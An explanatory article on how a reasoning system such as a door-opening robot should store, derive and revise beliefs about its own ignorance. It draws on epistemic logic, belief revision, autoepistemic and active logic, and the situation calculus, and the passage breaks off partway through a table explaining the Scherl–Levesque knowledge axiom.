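# When a machine's stored beliefs, including "I do not know X", should change and when they should persist

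## What a stored fact about one's own knowledge is, and what makes it stable

A stored fact about one's own knowledge is an entry in a reasoning system's memory that describes the system's information rather than the outside world. For example, the entry "I do not know whether the door is open" can become false without any change to the door, if somebody switches on a light that lets the system see it. Most of the theory for handling such entries comes from epistemic logic and belief revision. Epistemic logic studies the principles that knowledge and belief obey, and its modern form goes back to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Belief revision studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew out of database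 research and philosophy and has been a separate subject since the mid-1980s. Both fields use "know" and "believe" to describe the information a system has, so the words apply to machines as well as people and do not require an inner life.

Suppose a robot has to get through a door with a keypad beside it. The door is closed, but the robot does not know whether it is open, because the light is poor and its camera cannot tell closed from slightly ajar. The key code is C1. The robot knows from its instructions that the code is C1 or C2, but nothing in its memory settles which, so it does not know the code.

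Write p for "the door is open". Ordinary speech runs together four statements about p that a memory has to keep apart.

| Statement | What makes it true | The robot at the door |
|---|---|---|
| p is false | The door is closed | True, though the robot cannot tell |
| I do not believe p | "The door is open" is missing from the robot's beliefs | True, and still true if the robot sees that the door is closed |
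| I do not know whether p | Neither p nor its negation follows from what the robot knows | True until the robot gets a good look |
| I believe that I do not know whether p | The robot's beliefs include the sentence "I do not know whether the door is open" | True only once the robot has formed that belief |

A program that confuses "I do not believe p" with "p is false" will conclude that a door is closed just because it has no entry saying the door is open. A program that confuses "I do not believe p" with "I do not know whether p" can conclude that it lacks knowledge it already has. For example, a robot that has seen that the door is closed does not believe the door is open, so it would wrongly conclude that it does not know whether the door is open.

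The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart, and confusing them causes most of the trouble. Not knowing whether p is a condition of the robot. It holds even if the robot's memory contains no sentence about it, as when the robot has never considered the door. Believing that one does not know whether p is an item in memory, which can be missing while the condition holds and can remain after the condition ends. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (2025) describes the case where the item is missing, calling an agent "Rumsfeld ignorant" of p if it is ignorant whether p and does not know that it is.

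### Knowing, in terms of possible worlds

The standard way to define "know" precisely uses possible worlds, which are the situations that an agent's information leaves open. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) says that an agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in all the situations the agent considers possible. In symbols, Kφ is true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible from w.

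For the robot there are four such worlds: the code is C1 and the door is closed (the actual world), C1 and open, C2 and closed, and C2 and open. The robot knows that the code is C1 or C2 because this is true in all four. It doesn't know that the code is C1, or that it is C2, because each is true in only two. Knowing that one of two things holds is therefore weaker than knowing which one. "The door is open" is also true in two worlds and false in two, so the robot doesn't know whether the door is open. In this picture, an agent doesn't know whether p when it considers both p and its negation possible. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the treatment of ignorance as "not knowing whether" to a 2004 paper by van der Hoek and Lomuscio.

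When the robot learns a fact, it rules out the worlds that conflict with that fact. If a technician tells the robot that the code is C1, it rules out the two C2 worlds and knows the code. The message should leave the robot's ignorance about the door unchanged, because the remaining worlds include one where the door is open and one where it is closed.

Theories of belief revision usually work with sentences instead of worlds. Their central object is the belief set, which contains all the sentences an agent is committed to. This set is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it includes everything that follows from its members. The two descriptions are compatible because the sentences true in every world an agent considers possible also form a closed set. But no physical memory is closed in this way. To address this, the philosopher Isaac Levi reads a belief set as what the agent is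 committed to believe, which is more than it actually believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts this reading.

The gap between the two matters in practice to a builder. Suppose the robot's memory had also contained the sentence "every door in the north corridor uses C1" in an old maintenance log, and its map had shown this door in the north corridor. "The code is C1" would then belong to its belief set. By the definition above, the robot would not be ignorant of the code, yet a lookup under "code for this door" would still return "C1 or C2". The same is true of people. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises the question of whether you know the prime factors of 1591. Anyone who can divide is committed to the answer (37 and 43), but hardly anyone has it ready. What an agent has at hand shades into what it could work out with effort, and a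 stored "I do not know" has to fall somewhere in that range.

Two principles, called positive and negative introspection, describe an agent's access to its own beliefs. Under positive introspection, an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p. Under negative introspection, an agent that does not believe p believes that it does not believe p. The counterparts for knowledge are Kp → KKp and ¬Kp → K¬Kp. Both hold automatically in the robot's four worlds. The robot cannot tell the four worlds apart, so in each of them it considers both an open and a closed door possible. "The robot does not know whether the door is open" is therefore true in all four worlds. The robot knows whatever is true in all four, so it knows that it does not know. In a real memory, some routine has to write the entry "I do not know whether the door is open", and some routine has to remove it.

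Negative introspection is the more disputed of the two, because an agent with limited reasoning would have to survey everything that follows from its information to be sure that p is not included. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the principle "clearly invalid for humans". It also rules out mistakes that a robot can make. Suppose the robot misreads a note and comes to believe that it knows the code is C2, when the code is C1. It does not know that the code is C2, so by negative introspection for knowledge, it knows that it does not know this. What it knows it also believes, so it believes both that it knows the code is C2 and that it does not. If its beliefs must be consistent, the misreading could never have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts Voorbraak's 1993 proof of the general result that, under these assumptions,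 an agent cannot believe that it knows p when p is false. A robot with a camera clearly can, so an entry that reads "I know the code" is a belief as open to error as the belief about the code.

### Why a robot needs to know what it does not know

A robot that stores facts about doors and codes should also store entries about its own knowledge, though leaving them out would be simpler. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the main reason in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He argued that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot decide a question from the information in its memory and must therefore look for the information outside.

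At the keypad, the robot can keep searching its memory, enter one of the two codes, or find someone to ask. The sensible choice depends on whether its memory could still yield the answer. While a search is running, the robot cannot tell whether it will eventually find the code, so without the conclusion "I do not know this and cannot work it out", it has no principled point at which to stop searching and go to the technician. The content of the entry also matters because it determines how the robot should find out what it does not know. It should ask someone who has the code, but it can check whether the door is open by moving its camera or pushing the door.

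In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), McCarthy gives the example of a robot that observes whether it knows a certain person's telephone number. He expected that finding out that it knows the number, or has a procedure for getting it, would be straightforward deduction. Establishing that it does not know is harder, and the methods for doing so are a separate subject. In an August 2004 talk, *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, he listed "knowledge and lack of knowledge" among the things such systems will be aware of, along with battery level and available memory. This grouping seems right, because whether a machine knows something is, like its battery level, an operating condition that affects what it should do next.

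He also thought that self-awareness would be of little use to a program that just computes an answer. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), he wrote that programs that maintain a persistent activity are a more likely place for it. The difficulty also starts with these programs, because they run long enough for their records to go out of date. The robot at the door is still running when the technician arrives, when the light comes on and when somebody resets the keypad, and each of these events is relevant to some of its entries but not others.

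### Stability as a two-sided requirement

A stored fact is stable, in the sense that matters to whoever builds the robot, if it changes when something calls for the change and otherwise stays. It can fail in two ways. A spurious change is a change in what the agent believes, or in what it records as unknown, that no new evidence, change in the world, valid inference or deliberate forgetting accounts for. A missed change is a belief or a record of not knowing that stays although something has happened that should have ended it. Between the two lies persistence: the fact carries over from one moment to the next because nothing relevant to it has happened. (Logicians and probability theorists also use "stable" in several narrower technical senses, which differ from this one and need their own definitions where they come up.)

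Suppose that at nine o'clock the robot at the keypad has "the code is C1 or C2" and "I do not know which" in memory, and at five past nine it has "the code is C1". The robot has received no message and derived nothing in between, so the change is spurious. Perhaps a routine that shortens old entries cut off the second half of the sentence. The robot now acts on a code it never learned. The code happens to be C1, so the door opens and nobody notices the error, but at the next door the same routine may leave the robot keying in wrong codes until the keypad locks it out. Whether the robot ends up with a true belief is therefore a poor test of whether its memory is working properly.

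As an example of a missed change, suppose the technician tells the robot that the code is C1, and the robot stores the code but keeps the entry "I do not know the code". If the planning routine checks that entry first, the robot goes to ask for a code it already has, and may well ask again after hearing the answer.

A check for contradictions may miss this, because a program that searches its memory for a sentence and its negation finds no such pair here. "The code is C1" and "the robot does not know the code" can both be true, and at nine o'clock both were. The problem arises only when the robot itself holds both, as in sentences of the form "p, but I do not believe that p". Philosophers call these Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore, who observed that nobody can coherently assert them.

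Records of not knowing are more exposed to this failure than ordinary facts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka took knowing something to include a commitment to hold on to it whatever further information arrives. Not knowing carries no such commitment, because an ignorant agent has to allow for situations in which it has learned more and is no longer ignorant. (This was also why he rejected negative introspection.) His standard for knowledge is too high for a robot whose keypad somebody can reset, but the asymmetry still holds under a weaker standard. As long as the code stays the same and the information is correct, learning more often turns ignorance of the code into knowledge of it, but never the reverse. The rule "keep every entry until something contradicts it" therefore suits "the code is C1" much better than it suits "I do not know the code".

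Either half of the requirement is easy to meet alone. A memory that nobody can write to never changes spuriously. One that erases itself every second and rebuilds itself from the sensors keeps nothing too long, but its owner has to supply the code again every second. Crude repairs tend to replace one failure with the other. For example, if the robot deletes all its records of ignorance whenever a message arrives, it will not ask for the code twice, but it will also lose the record that it does not know whether the door is open.

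Guarding against missed changes also depends on what the robot would notice. McCarthy's notes of 2004 contain two formulas about a battery, one in which the machine knows it would notice a low battery and another, which might describe a machine with a faulty sensor, in which it knows it could miss one. He expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be quite useful. For example, once the robot has had a good look and stored "the door is closed", it can keep that entry for as long as it stands watching in good light, because it would notice the door opening. After it has driven round the corner, not having seen anyone open the door is much weaker evidence that the door is still closed.

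Under the definition of spurious change, a stored fact may properly change on four grounds: new evidence, a change in the world, inference, and deliberate forgetting. If the technician tells the robot the code, the robot has new evidence and should remove "I do not know the code." A change in the world can create ignorance as well as end it. If somebody resets the keypad to an unknown number, a robot that knew the code no longer does. (Belief revision theory treats new evidence and a changed world differently, as revision and update respectively.) Inference needs no outside event. The robot with the old maintenance log works out the code by combining "every door in the north corridor uses C1" with its map. Strictly, the definition of not knowing implies that this robot was never ignorant, so the inference corrects a mistaken record of ignorance. Forgetting counts only if it is deliberate.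 A robot that erases the code at the end of its shift because a security policy requires it should then record that it does not know the code. If a disk fault destroys the same entry, the change is spurious, even though the two memories may afterwards be identical.

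## Choosing whether to store "I do not know X" or work it out when asked

The robot at the keypad can store an entry that reads "I do not know the code" and look it up whenever a plan depends on the code. Or it can store no such entry and work out, each time the question comes up, whether the rest of its memory determines the code. Reading an entry takes one lookup, however large the memory is, but the entry goes out of date as soon as the robot learns the code. An answer worked out on the spot is always current because it comes from whatever is in memory at that moment, but the computation can be long and in some settings may never end.

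Database designers face a similar choice when they decide whether to save the result of a query or run the query again. The choice is harder with ignorance, because "My memory does not settle the code" depends on every entry in the memory, old or new, while "The code is C1" might depend on a single message from the technician. Any entry might settle the code, so a routine that keeps a stored record of ignorance up to date has to check everything that enters the memory.

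### Unknown is different from false

The method that takes the least computation is to search memory for a fact and treat its absence as the answer. Databases do this under the closed-world assumption, named by Raymond Reiter in 1978, which treats a simple fact such as "door 14 is open" as false if it does not follow from the database. The corresponding procedure is negation as failure, which Keith Clark analysed in the same year. A program searches for a proof of the fact and, if the search ends without one, concludes that the fact is false. The programming language Prolog works this way.

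Both methods answer "false" where the robot needs "unknown". Neither "the code is C1" nor "the code is C2" follows from the robot's memory, so the closed-world assumption adds "the code is not C1" and "the code is not C2". Together, these contradict "the code is C1 or C2", which is already in memory. For the door, the conclusion depends on which predicate the programmer chose. If the predicate is for open doors, the robot concludes from the missing entry that the door is not open, whereas a predicate for closed doors would lead it to conclude that the door is not closed.

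The closed-world assumption is safe where a list is complete. Claßen and Neuss, in *Knowledge-Based Programs with Defaults in a Modal Situation Calculus*, use it for part of a program that moves an agent through a grid of rooms, some of which hold a deadly pit or monster. The program lists every passage between rooms, so the agent concludes that any unlisted passage does not exist. By contrast, the agent regards a room as dangerous unless it knows the room is safe, and it drops this conclusion when its sensors rule out a pit and the monster. If the program had applied the closed-world assumption to pits as well, the agent would have treated every unexplored room as free of them.

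Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, considers a household robot that has to report whether anyone phoned while its owner was out. The robot could search its memory, find no call, and answer no. Schubert thinks this strategy is extremely hazardous, because the search may not end and because it hides an assumption that the robot's information about calls is complete, when the robot may have been out of earshot for a while. He proposes that the robot instead reason from explicit beliefs about its own hearing and memory. It believes that it hears the phone whenever it is conscious and within earshot, that it remembers calls for at least several days, and that, according to its log, it was conscious and within earshot the whole time. Since it remembers no call, it concludes that there was none. If that answer is wrong, someone can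 check the premises to find the faulty one.

### Why a failed search does not establish ignorance

A more careful robot would search for a proof that the code is C1 and a proof that it is not, and conclude that it does not know only if both searches fail. This works if the searches always end and never miss a proof.

In first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some", no search meets both conditions. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of first-order sentences, whether a given sentence follows from it. Some programs will find a proof whenever one exists, but they may run forever when none does. The robot has no general way to distinguish a search that will never end from one that needs another minute. A builder can add a time limit, but if the search reaches it, the robot can conclude only "I found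 no proof in two seconds".

That conclusion is still useful, and Schubert's account of belief depends on something like it. He assumes a question-answering procedure, ASK, that does a limited amount of work. The robot knows a sentence if ASK returns yes and does not know it if ASK returns no. The work, though limited, can be considerable, for example when someone asks whether you currently believe that Copenhagen is north of Rome. On this definition, the robot can always find out whether it knows something.

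However, this property differs from not knowing in the sense of possible worlds. The robot with the old maintenance log has a memory that determines the code, but a short ASK may still return no. A builder has to decide which of the two properties a record describes, because more thinking might produce the code after a short ASK has failed, but it cannot if the code does not follow from memory.

Gödel's theorems also make it hard to prove that a sentence does not follow from a theory. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that some sentence does not follow from a theory also shows that the theory is consistent. A consistent theory strong enough to describe its own proofs cannot prove its own consistency. Perlis states in *Autocircumscription* that, under very general conditions, such a theory therefore cannot prove, for any sentence, that the sentence is not one of its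 theorems. The conclusion "my beliefs do not settle the code" therefore has to come from an addition to those beliefs, or from a separate program that inspects them.

### Showing that both answers are possible

McCarthy proposed to get round Gödel's theorem with relative consistency proofs, a technique Gödel himself used in his 1940 work on set theory. The robot shows that if its beliefs are consistent, they stay consistent when it adds a particular answer. It does not have to prove that the beliefs are consistent in the first place. If it can do this for both "the code is C1" and "the code is C2", its beliefs do not settle whether either is true. McCarthy expected that the cases of main interest to AI would not need the complications of Gödel's proof.

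Perlis turned a related idea into a rule that a program can apply. It starts from circumscription, an earlier method of McCarthy's for assuming that a predicate applies to as few things as the known facts allow. Circumscription looks for an alternative reading of the predicate that still makes all the known facts true. Perlis kept that part and dropped the assumption about few things. His rule is:

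A[Z] ∧ ¬W[Z] → ¬K W[P]

Here A[P] stands for everything the robot has stored about a predicate P, W[P] is the sentence in question, and Z is another reading of P. If the stored facts are true and the sentence is false when Z replaces P, then the robot has not concluded the sentence.

At the keypad, let P(x) mean "x is the code". The stored facts are "P(C1) or P(C2)" and "C1 and C2 are different". If we read P(x) as "x is identical to C2" instead, the stored facts are true, because C2 is identical to itself, and "P(C1)" is false, because C1 is not identical to C2. The rule therefore gives ¬K P(C1), meaning the robot has not concluded that the code is C1. Reading P(x) as "x is identical to C1" shows in the same way that the robot has not concluded that the code is C2, or that the code is not C1. These two readings are enough to show that the robot does not know whether the code is C1.

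The conclusion is sound as long as the stored facts are consistent. Perlis also used an example of this form to show why the robot should stop there. If it also assumes that whatever it has not concluded is false, it rejects both codes and contradicts itself. He uses "oracle" for the finding that nothing known rules out a conclusion, and "jump" for the decision to adopt that conclusion. Recording ignorance requires only the oracle. The method's weakness is that someone or something must find a suitable reading, and no procedure finds one in every case where one exists.

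The search always ends, however, if the memory contains only a fixed number of yes-or-no facts and the connections between them. The robot can then use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false to the facts that makes every stored sentence true. It runs the solver once with "the code is C1" added to memory and once with "the code is not C1" added. If the solver finds an assignment both times, the robot does not know whether the code is C1. The number of possible assignments doubles with each fact, so twenty facts give more than a million. Solvers usually avoid examining most of them, but no known method is fast on every problem.

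### Only knowing

A description of what an agent knows usually does not rule out that it knows more. McCarthy met this problem in a puzzle about three wise men. A king paints a white spot on each man's forehead, tells them that at least one spot is white, and asks each in turn whether he knows the colour of his own. The first two do not know, and from this the third works out that his own spot is white. But seeing two white spots does not imply that the first man is ignorant of his own, since he might also have looked in a mirror. In a 1977 note to *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle* (McCarthy, 1975), McCarthy reported that Chris Goad had found a way to state that a person knows only what follows from a certain set of facts. The first two men's ignorance could then be proved instead of assumed, although McCarthy still found Goad's axioms unsatisfactory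 in some respects.

Hector Levesque later made this idea into an operator, O, for "all I know is". An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible. It only-knows φ if it also considers possible every world where φ is true, so it has ruled out only the worlds that conflict with φ.

For the robot at the keypad, K(the code is C1 or C2) is compatible with also knowing that the code is C1, but O(the code is C1 or C2) is not, because the robot must then consider possible every world in which the code is C1 or C2. So the robot does not know which code is right, or whether the door is open, which the formula does not mention. *A Semantical Account of Progression in the Presence of Defaults* gives another example of ignorance about something not mentioned. If all an agent knows is that an object is fragile and unbroken, together with the laws about dropping and repairing things,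 then after dropping the object it knows that the object is broken. It does not know that the object is made of glass, and nobody had to write down that it doesn't know this.

When a program works out its ignorance from its memory, its builder assumes that the memory contains everything the agent knows. Only knowing is the clearest statement of this assumption. If some of the robot's information is somewhere else, such as a second database or a map file that the reasoner does not read, then "all I know is" is false of the reasoner's memory, and the derived ignorance may be false too. Only knowing also defines the right answer but gives no way to compute it. Perlis points out that Levesque's version with "every" and "some" lacks a proof procedure of the kind a reasoning program would need.

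### Rules that mention the agent's own beliefs

So far the robot's memory has held only facts about doors and codes, but builders also want rules such as "if you do not believe that the keypad is locked, assume that it accepts codes". Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic (1985) is a theory of what an agent with such rules should believe. Here Lp means "it is believed that p".

A *stable set* is a set of sentences T with three properties. It contains all its logical consequences. If it contains φ, it contains Lφ. If it does not contain φ, it contains ¬Lφ. The last two conditions are positive and negative introspection, so a stable set describes an agent with complete and correct access to its own beliefs. But a stable set can contain beliefs that nobody gave the agent any reason for. A *stable expansion* of a base A (the sentences that the builder put in) is a set T that satisfies the equation

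T = the consequences of A ∪ {Lφ : φ is in T} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ is not in T}.

T contains exactly what follows from the base together with a correct report of what T contains and lacks. Because T appears on both sides of the equation, we find an expansion by guessing its contents and checking whether the equation returns them. The keypad base, "the code is C1 or C2", has exactly one expansion, which correctly contains "I do not believe that the code is C1" and the same sentence for C2.

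Adding rules about belief to a base can change its number of expansions. In each of the three bases below, the only guess that matters is whether p is in the set.

| Base | Guess: p is not in the set | Guess: p is in the set | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {¬Lp → q} | ¬Lp gives q, and nothing gives p. The guess holds. | Nothing gives p. The guess fails. | One, containing q |
| {Lp → p} | Nothing gives p. The guess holds. | Lp gives p. The guess holds. | Two, one with p and one without |
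| {¬Lp → p} | ¬Lp gives p. The guess fails. | Nothing gives p. The guess fails. | None |

The base {¬Lp → q} is an ordinary default. Let p be "the keypad is locked" and q be "the keypad accepts codes". The robot believes that the keypad accepts codes because it has no reason to believe that the keypad is locked. Adding p to the base removes ¬Lp, and therefore q, even though p contradicted nothing. The standard postulates of belief revision do not allow this.

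A designer must therefore keep q distinct from facts that the robot has observed. In an earlier version of Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic, the agent assumed that objects are fragile unless it knew otherwise, and it could not distinguish that conclusion from a hard fact. When it then sensed that an object was not fragile, its beliefs became inconsistent. They fixed this by using separate operators for what the agent knows for sure and what it believes by default. A designer can make the same distinction by labeling each entry.

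With {Lp → p}, the base leaves open whether the robot believes p. Suppose the builder writes "if my memory contains a code for this door, that code is right". A robot with no entry for C1 has a coherent set of beliefs. So does a robot whose memory gained C1 through a copying fault, because the belief in C1 then supports itself. Whether the robot holds this belief depends on its history, and nothing in the base would remove it. Claßen and Neuss use this base to show where autoepistemic logic differs from Reiter's default logic. Their operator for Reiter's logic accepts a set of possible worlds only if no larger set also satisfies the definition. This rules out the expansion with p, since an agent that does not believe p considers more worlds possible. That version suits a builder who wants beliefs to have outside support.

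The base {¬Lp → p} has no coherent outcome, and it is easy to write by mistake. A builder who wants C1 as the factory setting should write "if I do not believe that the code is *not* C1, then it is C1", which has one expansion, containing C1. If the second "not" is left out, the rule becomes "if I do not believe that the code is C1, then it is C1". A program that applies this rule literally will add C1, which makes the condition false, then withdraw C1, which makes the condition true again, and so on. Each of these changes is spurious, since no information has arrived. The designer should check for bases of this kind before the robot runs.

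None of this can happen if no sentence in the base mentions the agent's beliefs, because there is then exactly one state in which the agent only-knows the base, as Claßen and Neuss note. Memories whose sentences can refer to other sentences by name carry an extra risk. An entry that reads "I do not believe this entry" has the same structure as {¬Lp → p}, and Perlis showed earlier that no consistent theory with such self-reference can have full positive and negative introspection.

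### Dated records

Each of these logics describes an agent that has finished reasoning, but a robot is usually still reasoning, and what it has worked out keeps changing. In Schubert's example, a robot has to say whether 76543 is prime. It replies that it does not immediately know, thinks, and then announces that the number is prime and that it now knows. It had been ignorant in the sense that it did not have the answer at hand, and inference alone changed that, with no new message or change in the world.

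Active logic is a family of logics for reasoning of this kind. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis set out its basis, under the name step logic, in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990). Time advances in numbered steps, and each inference step takes one time step. Beliefs normally carry over to the next step, but the agent updates its belief about the current time at each step. K(5, φ) means that φ was among the agent's beliefs at step 5, whether or not it followed from them. If the agent is considering φ and φ was not among its beliefs at step 5, then at step 6 it can add ¬K(5, φ), "at time 5 I did not know φ".

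Suppose the robot has retrieved three facts by time 5: this door is door 14, door 14 is in the north corridor, and every door in the north corridor uses code C1. It also has the question of whether this door's code is C1.

| Time | What the robot adds |
|---|---|
| 5 | The three facts and the question |
| 6 | "This door is in the north corridor"; "at time 5 I did not know that the code is C1" |
| 7 | "The code is C1"; "at time 6 I did not know that the code is C1" |
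| 8 | Nothing further about not knowing the code |

At time 7 the robot believes that the code is C1 and also holds a record that it did not know this at time 6. The two are consistent, and the record will stay true whatever the robot learns later. If the record had read "I do not know that the code is C1", without a date, the robot would have held a Moore sentence unless some routine had found and deleted the old entry at the moment the new one arrived. An undated record can become false at the next step, so a robot that needs a step to inspect its memory can't be sure that "I do not know" is still true by the time it has written it down.

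McCarthy similarly thought a robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, so that it could refer to its past beliefs. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) describes a "mental situation calculus", in which observations and inferences are events that lead from one mental situation to the next. A robot using it can conclude that it does not *yet* have the information to solve a problem.

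Dating an entry does not fully solve the problem of missed changes. To conclude from "I did not know at time 5" that the robot is ignorant now, the planner must assume that nothing relevant has happened since. That assumption can be wrong, just as an undated entry can go stale, but the date lets a program check it against the times of later messages and inferences. The builder also has to limit the number of records, since a robot that writes one for every open question at every step will soon fill its memory. It is enough to record each failed search, with its time, what the robot searched and how much effort it spent.

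### A rule for choosing

If the relevant part of its memory is small and the search is certain to end, the robot should work out whether it knows X when asked. Otherwise it should store a dated record of the failed search. It should store an undated "I do not know X" only if the builder can guarantee that every process that could add the answer also deletes the entry.

The main argument for working out "I do not know X" when asked is that no routine has to delete a stored copy when the technician speaks. The two codes and the state of the door need only a handful of yes-or-no facts, and a solver can check them faster than the robot can move its arm. The argument weakens as the memory grows, when the planner repeats the same query many times a second, or when the stored facts need full first-order logic.

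Besides being faster, storing lets the robot keep a record of failed searches. If it has spent a minute going through the maintenance logs without finding the code, the record will stop it from searching the same logs again. The robot also cannot work out some relevant facts by inspecting its beliefs about doors and codes. For example, it may have asked at reception at ten past nine and found that nobody there knew the code. Unless it stores that event, it will go back and ask again.

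Stored records of ignorance are much safer if the planner looks for the missing fact before acting on them. A robot that has stored the code but kept the old record will then find the code and skip the trip to the technician. This check misses any answer the robot could infer but hasn't yet. How hard the robot should look for such an answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. A quick lookup is enough when the mistake would be an unnecessary question to the technician, which takes a few minutes, but a robot that is about to have the lock drilled out should search again.

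A middle course also follows from McCarthy's method. When the robot establishes that it does not know the code, it has found two situations that fit everything in its memory, one with C1 and one with C2. It can keep both with the record. When it learns a new fact about the same unchanged world, it first checks whether each situation still fits, which takes far less computation than searching from the beginning. "The technician's name is Ana" fits both, so the record stands. "The code is not C2" rules out one of them, so the robot looks for another situation in which the code is not C1. It finds none, so it deletes the record and stores C1 as the code.

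## Deciding which events may end a state of not knowing

A robot that has stored one situation with C1 and one with C2 can test each new fact against both, as long as the world has not changed since then. If the fact is new because something has just happened, the same test can give the wrong answer. The database researchers Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon illustrated this in 1991 with an example about a book and a magazine.

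### Learning a fact and making it true

Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two objects, one of them a book, is on a table, but not which one, so it considers two worlds possible. The robot can then store the sentence "the book is on the table" because it sees the book there, or because it ordered a second machine to make sure that the book is there and the machine reports that it has done so.

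| World before | After the robot sees the book | After the machine carries out the order |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Only the book | Only the book |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Ruled out | The book and the magazine |

If the robot sees the book, the table is as it was before, so the robot rules out the possibility that only the magazine was there and now knows that the magazine is not on the table. If the machine carries out the order, either the book was already there or the machine put it there with the magazine. The robot then knows that the book is on the table, but still does not know whether the magazine is. Learning that the book is on the table therefore ends the robot's ignorance about the magazine only in the first case. Seeing the book calls for revision because the world is unchanged, while the order calls for update because the world may have changed.

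Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, list the standard rules for both. Under the AGM rules for revision, if a new sentence φ is consistent with the belief set K, the result is K together with φ and everything that follows from the two. "Exactly one of them is on the table" and "the book is on the table" imply that the magazine is not there. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule for update takes one world at a time:

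K ⋄ φ = the sentences that belong to w ⋄ φ for every w in [K]

Here [K] contains every complete description of the world that fits K. The agent updates each description separately and then believes only what is true in all the results. The rules do not determine what happens to the magazine when the book arrives. The builder has to supply laws for every action, including a law about putting things down, which implies that the magazine stays where it is.

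The update also removes one of the robot's beliefs. The robot used to know that the book and the magazine were not both on the table, and afterwards it does not, even though "the book is on the table" contradicted nothing it knew. The AGM rules for revision never allow new information to remove a belief when it is consistent with everything already believed.

Suppose the robot knows that the keypads on doors 14 and 15 have the same code, which is C1 or C2. If the technician tells it that door 14 uses C1, it also learns the code for door 15. If the technician instead resets door 14 to C1 and tells the robot, it learns only the code for door 14, since door 15 may still use C2. A program that stores both events as "door 14: C1" loses the information needed to decide whether to keep the record "I do not know the code for door 15". The program should therefore also store whether each message reports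 a standing fact or a change. If a message could mean either, the robot should keep every possibility allowed by at least one reading. In this example, it would keep the record about door 15 and may ask one unnecessary question as a result.

The distinction between revision and update also affects how the robot judges its past beliefs. In the theory of Shapiro and colleagues, an agent that switches from believing φ to believing ¬φ through revision also believes that it was mistaken before, whereas an agent that switches through update believes that it was right at the time. A robot that tracks how reliable its sources are needs this distinction, because a code that somebody has since reset is not evidence against the person who supplied it.

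### The situation calculus and the frame problem

A robot goes through long sequences of events, some of which change the world and some of which only give the robot information. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing such sequences. McCarthy introduced it in 1963, and Raymond Reiter later developed the version that most current work uses. A *situation* is a history of the actions so far. S0 is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A *fluent* is a property that can differ between situations, such as Open(s), "the door is open in s". Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s.

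Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting in Action*, describe the robot at the keypad in this language. Besides forgetting, their robot has four actions. It can look whether the door is open (isopen), fetch the code from a database (getkey), enter the code (usekey) and go into the room (enter). Looking and fetching are always possible. The other axioms are:

Poss(usekey, s) ≡ ∃c Key(c, s) ∧ ¬Open(s)

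Poss(enter, s) ≡ Open(s) ∧ ¬InRoom(s)

Open(do(a, s)) ≡ Open(s) ∨ a = usekey

Key(c, do(a, s)) ≡ Key(c, s)

InRoom(do(a, s)) ≡ InRoom(s) ∨ a = enter

The two axioms for Poss give the conditions for entering the code (there is a code and the door is closed) and for going in (the door is open and the robot is still outside). The other three are *successor state axioms*, which are Reiter's solution to the frame problem.

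The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. If a program uses only strict deduction, a rule that entering the code opens the door does not let it conclude that the code is still the same afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a builder with M actions and N properties would have to write almost M × N extra axioms to cover the non-effects. The robot has four actions and three fluents, so there are twelve pairs. Entering the code affects the door and going in affects the robot's position, so the other ten pairs would each need an axiom stating that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Builders instead want a general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does, which the encyclopedia calls the common sense law of inertia.

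Reiter's approach needs only one axiom for each fluent. The axiom for Open is "the door is open after an action if and only if it was open before or the action was entering the code". Because the axiom covers everything that can affect the door, the builder does not need to write anything about the other actions. This works only if the builder's list is complete. If the door has a spring that closes it after a minute and the builder left the spring out, the robot will keep believing that the door is open, which is a missed change.

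### One axiom for what the robot considers possible

The frame problem also applies to knowledge. If the robot does not know the code and looks at the door, it should still not know the code afterwards, and writing a separate axiom for every such pair of action and unknown fact would be tedious. Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions*, built on earlier work by Robert Moore to extend Reiter's solution to knowledge. They treat "the robot considers this situation possible" as one more fluent with its own successor state axiom.

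The fluent is K(s′, s), which means that in situation s the robot could, as far as it knows, be in s′. Logicians call s′ *accessible* from s. Know(φ, s) then means that φ is true in every situation accessible from s. Vaezian (2019), in *On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge*, gives the axiom in the form that later work treats as standard, which Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem*, set out:

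K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′ [ s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ K(s′, s) ∧ Poss(a, s′) ∧ sr(a, s′) = sr(a, s) ]

The right-hand column of this table puts the axiom into one English sentence, from top to bottom.

| Part of the axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ | After doing a in s, the robot considers s″ possible if and only if |
| ∃s′ | there is some situation s′ such that |
| s″ = do(a, s′) | s″ results from doing the same action in s′, |
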